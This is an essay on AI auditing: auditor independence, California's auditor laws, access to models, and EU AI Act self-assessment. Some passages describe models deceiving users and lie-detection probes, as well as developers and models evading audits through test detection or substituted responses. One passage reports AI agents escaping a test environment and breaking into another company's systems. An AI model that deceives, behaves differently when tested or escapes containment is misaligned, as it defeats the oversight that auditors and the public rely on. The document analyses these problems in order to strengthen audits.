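Auditors paid by the company they audit can still criticize it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil-rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the firm that later monitored Upstart. Their final report in 2020 called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change they asked for. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites the audit as an example of the risk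 of audit washing, although it accepts that the auditors were independent. The case seems better described as a failure of enforcement, because a more independent auditor would have had no more power to make Facebook comply.

The same paper describes a worse case. The FTC often requires a company that has violated privacy to hire an outside assessor, who compares the company's practices with goals the company set for itself. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against some of its services. An assessor can report full compliance if the company's goals are easy to meet.

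### Comparing the remedies

Random assignment removes the main incentive in the invented example, because the audit firm's future work no longer depends on pleasing the client. A pooled fee also stops the client from withholding payment or negotiating a cheaper, less thorough audit. For AI, a regulator could charge each provider a levy and pay auditors from the proceeds. Fees would be hard to set because one audit might take a week and another six months. The regulator would also have to stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, since a consulting contract could again give them a reason to please those companies.

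A less drastic version, suggested by the Upstart monitorship, is to let a company's critics approve or reject its auditor. Upstart signed the contract with the monitor, but two organisations that had reason to be critical of the company agreed to the appointment. Giving critics this power would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor. However, it works only where organised critics exist, and many small providers have none.

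Rotation is the weakest remedy on its own. In the example, a firm in the first year of a three-year limit would still expect $40,000 from keeping the client for two more years, twice the expected cost of a false pass. The client would still choose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. A new auditor also needs time to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation before the accounting reforms of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

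Accreditation failed in Gujarat as well. The board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did little because nobody routinely checked the readings. Accreditation is still useful for excluding people who lack the necessary skills, but the trial suggests that many auditors had those skills and no reason to do a good audit.

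Liability would make a false pass more expensive for auditors. A rejected applicant usually has no contract with the auditor and may struggle to sue, so a legislature would need to create a right to sue. If liability were too broad, auditors would probably write vaguer opinions, and small firms might be unable to get insurance. Limiting liability to reports that an auditor knew were false or prepared recklessly would avoid most of these problems and still cover the kind of conduct seen in Gujarat.

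Public auditors have no client to lose, but a government can underfund them or discourage them from examining its own systems. The trial suggests that a small number of them could check private auditors' work by repeating a random fifth of the audits. With 1,000 audits a year, they would repeat 200, and the private auditors would not know in advance which ones.

Uninvited auditors avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they investigate, but they need protection from those companies. In 2020, in a case brought by Christo Wilson and other academics, a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the main US computer-hacking law merely by breaking a website's terms of service. A company can still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers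 who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, saying that the researchers had broken its rules on data collection.

A law could protect such work if the researchers safeguard personal data and avoid disrupting the service. The researchers may be biased too, since an advocacy group can want a damning result as much as a paid auditor wants a clean one. Publishing their data and methods, as far as privacy allows, lets others check their findings. Uninvited auditors can't be relied on to examine every system, so compulsory audits would still be needed.

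Of these remedies, combining random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks has by far the best evidence. It also requires the most from a regulator, which may explain why legislators tend to start with accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two acts on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organisation, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

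The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for approval, what they must show and when the agency may withdraw their status. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The act explicitly leaves companies free to develop and use AI without hiring an approved organisation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, calls the framework voluntary.

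An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026, included a state commission that would write standards for AI audits. In August, BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the removal of the commission and the standards, but still considered a state framework for these organisations premature.

The legislature had earlier dropped a provision that would have made audit washing more profitable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, the bill once told courts to presume that the developer of a certified AI system had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is a clear improvement, because companies that could buy legal protection with a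 certificate would have had more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 has more practical force. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or audit a company if their relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Ordinary payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving them a chance to respond. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

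The rule on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

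The act's rules on reporting are better. The auditor must state the scope, the limitations and any important gaps in the evidence or access, which would have helped readers of the HireVue audit. But the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and no one has to publish it. Neither act stops a company from choosing its auditor or dropping one that gives it a bad result. The old system in Gujarat had comparable protections on paper.

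The two acts cover social and economic harms only indirectly. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include hiring and pricing software, but a "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of a hiring tool's safeguards against illegal discrimination would probably qualify, while one that measures how much money shoppers lose in a legal price test probably would not.

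SB 813 refers to the risks of AI without listing any. The agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, but it has to consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups only as appropriate. The approval criteria could therefore focus on the dangers of advanced models and barely cover wages or credit.

The registration rule could also be read to cover uninvited auditors, because the act has no explicit exemption for academics or journalists. Someone who sends test applications to a hiring tool from outside is probably not auditing the company's internal controls, so the rule probably doesn't apply. The agency can adopt regulations and should use them to make this clear, because even a weak legal threat could discourage a small research group.

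MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the acts as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. This is the best argument for them, because if California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a register and a way to remove bad auditors. It will still have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors.

### Independence of tools and evidence

These remedies all concern people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor free of financial conflicts can still depend on the audited company in other ways. They propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing.

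| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence could withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | Nothing, because it is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the system, but not by the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Alteration after someone recorded it |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Fabrication before anyone recorded it |

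The scale for shared components works similarly. Suppose an auditor uses a language model to read rejected CVs and pick out people who were qualified. If the hiring tool uses the same model, both may undervalue applicants who took time off to raise children. Let *p* be the chance that each misses a qualified applicant, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both miss the same person is then

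$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the audited model and the auditor's model each miss 20% of qualified applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of qualified applicants are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 12%. With perfect correlation, both models miss the same 20%, so the auditor's model catches none of the applicants the audited model missed.

Adding more reviewers that use the same model helps less than one might expect. For *n* reviewers, the equivalent number of independent ones is

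$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above two. A person who repeats the important checks shares none of the system's components, but may still find the same cases difficult.

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit sufficient for software that scores an application and leaves the decision to a person. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, including a 0.6 chance that an internal team reports what it finds, rather than from measurements of real audits.

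The scale for evidence is useful for ordinary systems too. The firm that checks Meta's housing ads would probably get a 2 for who controls it, since Meta pays it, but only a 1 for its evidence, since Meta supplies the totals. An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any scale, so the firm's work could get no more than a 1. Using the lowest grade prevents a company from making up for unreliable records by hiring a prestigious auditor. But it also gives an audit that is weak on one scale the same grade as an audit that is weak on all three, so regulators should publish the grade for each scale.

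The first scale seems too generous. Gujarat's old auditors would score 2 out of 3 on it, because they were separate organisations paid by the plants, but they falsely passed 29% of readings. The difference between a 2 and a 3 may matter more than the difference between any other two grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander add that evidence can be authentic and still incomplete. They want auditors to state which population each record came from and what it excluded. Upstart's loan records, for example, left out everyone the company had refused, so they could mislead an auditor about accuracy even without any tampering.

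## What auditors need to see, and how trade secrets are protected

Auditors can't tell what is missing from a set of records unless they know what else the company holds. Companies resist showing everything, sometimes for good reasons, but a company hiding a fault can give the same reasons. A law on audits therefore has to specify what auditors may see, based on what each kind of evidence can establish.

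### What each level of access adds

An auditor with black-box access could test whether a CV-matching tool treats older applicants worse by submitting 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation. If the CV with the earlier year gets the lower grade in 150 pairs and the higher grade in only 20, the tool is reacting to age or to something closely related to it. The auditor would then know that the fault exists, but not what caused it.

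Such a test is more sensitive when auditors can see the scores behind the grades. If a "strong" grade starts at 75 points and the earlier graduation year lowers a CV from 80 points to 77, both versions still get a "strong" grade. An auditor who saw only the grades would miss the three-point penalty, which would push applicants just above the cut-off into a lower grade.

To score a CV, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An auditor who can read the activations can check whether they contain information about the applicant's age, even when the CV doesn't state it. If they do, the model could use age in its scoring. To test whether it does, the auditor has to change the activations that carry this information and see whether the score changes.

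Auditors can use training data to find the cause of a fault. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an auditor who tests an insurer's pricing system with made-up applications and finds that customers in some parts of town pay more. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor traces the gap to old data, from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and reported more accidents. The outside test found the problem, but the insurer also needed to know the cause to fix it properly.

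Documents and staff can show what a company knew. In another of Farley and Lansang's examples, a supplier of automatic polls for news sites knows that its software favours controversial polls. It bans certain words, but because the polls attract readers, it never checks whether the ban worked. Anyone can see a tasteless poll, but only internal records or employees could reveal that the supplier hadn't checked.

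None of this shows what happened to real applicants, which an auditor needs to know to calculate error rates or lost income. Employers have records of who got an interview, who got the job and sometimes how well they did it. These records reveal almost nothing about how the tool works, so sharing them poses little risk to the provider's trade secrets. But they can be harder to get than the code, as the Mobley case showed, which is another reason the duty to cooperate should cover employers.

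### How much access is enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors published *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who can see inside a model can search for failures more effectively and interpret what they find. They also argued that documents and training data help auditors decide what to test. The paper became a standard reference for people who want auditors to have more access.

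Later evidence is more mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. But it also cites a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

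Goyal and colleagues, who include Daniel Ho of *Outsider Oversight*, measured how far access can be traded for data and compute. Access ranged from the model's answer alone, through its raw score, to its hidden layers, the successive stages at which it computes activations. Data meant the number of queries, and compute meant the size of the "probe", a small neural network that the researchers trained to do the auditor's job. They tested combinations of access, data and compute on three tasks and ran each combination 64 times.

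In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on randomly generated data, deliberately making some fairer than others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these, supplying the true gaps, and then used it to estimate the gaps of models not used in its training, using four to 100 queries.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to a different one. The developer picks a similar input that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to tell the substituted responses from honest ones.

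The lie-detection task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some transcripts, the model was instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts and then tested on detecting lies in new ones.

For the manipulation and lie-detection tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

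| Task | More queries | A larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the error by 4–10 percentage points with moderately large probes | Cuts it by 2–10 points | Cuts it by 1–3 points |
| Catching manipulated responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | Adds 0.13 at the layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less per layer |

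The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so auditors can calculate it from the outputs alone. As with the impact ratio, the main limit is the number of people in each group, so sending more CVs helps more than access to the hidden layers.

This is useful evidence against delaying bias audits until companies agree to open up their models, but the test was much easier than a real audit. Each classifier had only five inputs, and one of them was the person's group, so the probe always had that information. The test also relied on 1,155 practice models with known gaps, which no auditor of hiring tools has. The finding about compute probably depends on the method too, since an auditor with plenty of queries can subtract one group's average from another's without training a neural network.

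Access mattered far more for catching manipulation. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Even so, an average of 0.69 means the probe ranked about three pairs in ten in the wrong order, which is too unreliable to support an accusation of fraud.

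Goyal and colleagues did not test access to the model's weights, which would make this task much easier. An auditor with a genuine copy of the model could run the query and compare the answer with the developer's. The main difficulty would be establishing that the copy is genuine.

In lie detection, a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. But probes that averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often made this worse. An auditor with generous access and a high test score could therefore still miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include in the data.

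Goyal and colleagues' charts also show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, chosen on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The researchers don't present the three tasks as representative of all audits. Their broader recommendation, that a law should set access, data and compute together for each type of audit, seems right even if the exact figures don't apply to other audits.

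### Showing the auditor a fairer system

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while a test was running. An AI provider could similarly give the auditor a specially adjusted version of its system, or identify the auditor's queries and answer them differently. Language models complicate audits further because they can sometimes detect a test without being programmed to.

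A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing which genuine records to supply. Suppose a hiring tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the company supplies 500 records for each sex, including 175 selected men and 175 selected women, the ratio in the sample is 1. In 2019 Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a company could choose such a sample so that it also resembles the full records in other respects, which makes the manipulation hard to detect.

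The obvious defence is for the auditor to draw the sample from a complete list of decisions. The auditor can check that the list is complete by comparing it with employers' own counts of applicants. The auditor can then rerun some of the applications on the version supplied for the audit and compare the results with the grades people received. If that version would grade 2% of applicants differently, rerunning 200 randomly chosen applications would reveal at least one difference about 98% of the time. Some generative tools give different answers to the same CV, so the auditor would have to run each CV through them several times and compare the averages.

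The copy that a provider keeps for re-checks could also carry a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints prove that two files are the same, but not that customers are using either of them, so someone still has to take a fingerprint from the live system, preferably without warning the provider.

Uninvited audits provide another check. If volunteers or test applicants get noticeably worse results through the ordinary website than the official auditor got, the regulator has a reason to investigate. Interviews with engineers may also help, since it is difficult to build a version adjusted for the audit without several people knowing. All this adds to the cost, but most of it is ordinary record-keeping and spot checks that don't require access to a model's internals.

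### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Providers can have legitimate reasons to object to showing their models. A hiring company's scoring method may be its main product, and an auditor who examines it may later examine a competitor's. If the details leaked, applicants could fill their CVs with whatever the tool rewards. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access carries risks, because people have used it to infer features of a model, extract training data and train imitations.

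Companies are harmed when their trade secrets reach rivals or the public, but a confidential auditor can see those secrets without causing that harm. Accountants routinely see unannounced results and customer lists. Every audit scheme in Raji and colleagues' survey gave auditors some confidential information, so AI providers would need to explain why their secrets can't be handled in the same way. The case for secrecy is also much stronger for a model's weights than for a count of rejected applicants.

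The simplest compromise is a secure room on the company's premises, where the auditor uses the company's equipment and can't take copies away. This protects the weights well, but the company can watch which queries the auditor runs and guess where the audit is heading. To limit this, the company could keep a log for detecting theft but withhold it from its product team until the audit ends.

With remote access, the auditor sends queries or analysis code to a protected server and gets back only the results. This is cheaper than travelling to an office and suits smaller audit firms. The regulator or another neutral body should preferably run the server, since the audited company could slow down or filter requests if it ran the server itself. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues described a cryptographic version, in which a company proves that an audit result came from a particular model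 without revealing the model. The auditor would still need evidence that this is the model customers use.

Confidentiality terms can temporarily bar auditors from working for competitors and limit sensitive details to the staff who need them. These terms should cover only information that needs protecting, because a company could suppress an audit's findings if the contract made everything the auditor learned confidential.

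The Upstart monitor handled redaction fairly well by reporting how much worse each alternative model performed on a confidential scale. Readers could compare the models without learning the company's error rates. A law could allow companies to remove formulas, code and security details from the public report, but not impact ratios, estimated losses or the auditor's opinion. The regulator would receive the full version, and the public report would state what kind of information had been removed.

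The records are about people who never agreed to an audit, so their privacy deserves more weight than it sometimes gets in these disputes. Removing names may not protect them. If an employer had three applicants over 60 and rejected them all, publishing "0 of 3" tells anyone who knows one of them that this person was rejected. Hiding every small group would prevent this but also remove those groups from the audit. It is better for the auditor to analyse the full records in a secure setting, compare people within each employer and publish only the result combined across employers.

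The strength of a security objection depends on what the auditor holds. Stealing a hiring model would mainly hurt its owner, but stealing a million job applications would hurt the applicants. That is a good reason to have auditors analyse personal data where it is already stored, but a weak reason to stop them from analysing it.

### Access for researchers without an invitation

Uninvited auditors sign no confidentiality terms and get no secure room, so they have to collect evidence from outside. Farley and Lansang quote one auditor who scrapes websites as saying that the "biggest barrier is probably legal", referring to the US computer-hacking law. They add that fear of the law persisted after courts had narrowed it, including in the 2020 ruling. A small research group may abandon a project because it can't afford a lawsuit, even one it might win.

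In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. The companies that most need testing are the least likely to promise this voluntarily, so a statute could instead stop companies from enforcing contract terms against responsible researchers. It would need to cover test accounts with invented applicants, because many companies forbid false profiles and auditors need them to submit matched CVs.

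Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data, which protection from lawsuits alone doesn't provide. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 let the regulator require a secure environment for sensitive data.

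The article's treatment of trade secrets is worth copying. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A trade secret can therefore change what researchers see or how they see it, but the platform can't refuse a request just by invoking one.

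Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, study publicly available data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this kind of access.

The procedure covers only a narrow range of social and economic harm. The research has to concern "systemic risks" from very large platforms. These risks include discrimination, so a study of who sees job ads on Facebook could qualify, but a study of Workday's matching tool or a bank's credit model would fall outside the rules. Extending the procedure to providers of hiring and credit systems would be a fairly modest change to the law, though regulators would have to vet many more requests.

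### What embedded evaluators give up

In late 2026 the largest AI companies began letting outside "embedded evaluators" work in their offices. They study dangerous behaviour by advanced models rather than hiring or credit decisions, but their contracts show what an auditor may have to accept when access depends on the company's consent.

Outside investigators had little access at first. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

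In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

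That is an improvement on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report under review. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, but it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so there was more to redact. The assessment states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

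METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers get an outsider's judgement but have to take it on trust, because they can't check most of the evidence. That much secrecy would be hard to justify in an audit of a hiring tool, where the central evidence is usually a set of totals that the company has little reason to keep secret.

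Funding is a separate problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat trial supports that view, though no company can create such a fund alone.

OpenAI's agreements with four organisations are more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes one of them in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected safety tests and transcripts. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing, supplies the equipment and approves each staff member involved. OpenAI also decides on any request for further access and can seek redactions. Transluce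 can't publish results about internal-only models.

Transluce keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes this committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation under examination, so it is no substitute for a regulator. Transluce also hopes for broader access in 2027. Because it needs OpenAI's permission to return, it has something to lose even without a fee.

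Other researchers consider the access too limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In her view, employees could have told assessors what they were missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

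A dispute over scope followed within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

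Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Both points are fair. They also explain why these evaluators have had to give up some independence to get access, since a company that can refuse access can also attach conditions to it.

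A compulsory audit would change that bargain if the law gave the auditor a right to the evidence, as the EU AI Act does for notified bodies. The company could still ask for a secure room or for redactions to the public report, but a regulator would settle disagreements. A two-week argument about access would use up a third of a six-week audit, so the law should require a decision within a few days and extend the audit if the company causes a delay.

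## How the EU AI Act checks high-risk systems, and how an independent audit differs

The AI Act gives notified bodies a right to evidence, but this will do little for job applicants, because the provider of a hiring tool never has to go to a notified body. The provider assesses the tool itself and declares that it complies. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, originally had in mind something closer to an independent audit.

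### From testing centres to self-assessment

In a February 2020 White Paper, the European Commission proposed an objective assessment of high-risk AI before it reached the market. Assessors could examine algorithms and training data, and the Commission wanted testing centres that could carry out independent audits. AI used in recruitment would always count as high-risk. For systems that were not high-risk, the Commission suggested only a voluntary label.

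In the public consultation that followed, 62% of respondents wanted a combination of checks before and after launch, 28% supported outside assessment of high-risk applications, and 21% supported self-assessment before launch. The respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, but their answers don't show much demand for self-assessment.

The Commission's bill of April 2021 nevertheless let providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. The Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to accumulate, and it relied on strong enforcement after launch. Recital 125, in the final Act's explanatory preamble, gives a similar reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and these systems pose different risks.

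That reason concerns the certifiers' lack of experience, so it should weaken as they learn. It is not evidence that providers are good at finding their own faults.

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the procedure but did not change who does the checking. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official record, lists the amendments as in force. They took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

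### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a provider wants to launch a new CV-matching tool in the EU in January 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows what the provider would have to do.

It first has to classify the tool. Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

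- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance. A tool that grades applicants' skills almost certainly does this, while software that converts CVs into a standard layout probably doesn't. A tool that highlights relevant keywords is a harder case, because its provider could describe it as preparatory, but a busy recruiter might read only the CVs with many highlights.

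The provider makes this decision itself. If it claims the exemption, it has to register the system in an EU database and document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see. The original Act required the database entry to summarise those reasons. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union deleted that requirement to reduce costs, so the entry will show which condition the provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies. Like Canada's questionnaire, the Act has a weakness in that nobody outside has to check the answer that spares a system from stricter rules. An authority that suspects a mistake can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the requirements.

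If this provider accepts that its tool is high-risk, the Act's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

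The Act sets no thresholds of its own. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in a self-assessment the provider makes that judgment. A provider could accept an impact ratio of 0.7 for applicants over 40, which might help employers break discrimination law, and nobody else would have to look at the figure before launch.

Testing by ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive personal data, which EU privacy law protects strictly. Article 4a lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if they have no other effective way to do it. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. Read literally, this could stop a provider from giving an independent auditor the records needed to repeat a test, so a law on audits would have to give auditors their own permission to use the data. Age and sex don't raise this problem, because EU law treats them as ordinary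 personal data.

### Harmonised standards

The Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers of hiring tools may use other methods, but they must describe in detail how they met the requirements.

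Much therefore depends on what the standards require. If a standard only required providers to choose a measure of bias and record the result, a tool with a terrible result could still conform. A standard that prescribed one measure and one threshold would prevent that, but a tool could meet it and still be unfair in another way, as Guha and colleagues warned about audits. An independent auditor would face the same choice of criteria, but would have less reason than the provider to interpret a vague standard in the provider's favour.

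Deciding how large a gap between groups is acceptable is also a political choice, and technical committees are an odd place to make it. The Act requires balanced representation of interests in the standards process. If the standards organisations don't produce a standard, or produce one that neglects fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt its own specifications, as long as no suitable standard is in place or expected soon.

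### Three checks and a signature

With its documents ready, the provider carries out the conformity assessment in Annex VI, which consists of three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written policies and procedures for developing and testing its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the tool's technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
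3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its plans for monitoring the tool after launch, match the documentation.

The provider wrote all the documents it is checking. Another part of the Act requires the provider to test the tool, but Annex VI doesn't require anyone to repeat those tests, and the staff who built the tool can also do the checks. The procedure would score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor, or 1 if the provider gave the checks to a separate team.

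The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A hiring tool will have no such number, and few employers will realise this means the provider checked its own work.

Finally, the provider registers the tool in a database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. The group figures could be useful to applicants, if providers consider it appropriate to include them. The detailed test reports, including those on discriminatory effects,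 stay in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years and shows to authorities.

Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers do not have to. A job applicant could therefore find the matching tool in the database but not learn which companies use it.

The self-assessment has no expiry date. The provider has to repeat it only after a "substantial modification", which means any change to the tool's intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects its compliance. If the tool keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could retrain a tool for years without a new assessment, though it would still have to monitor how the tool performs.

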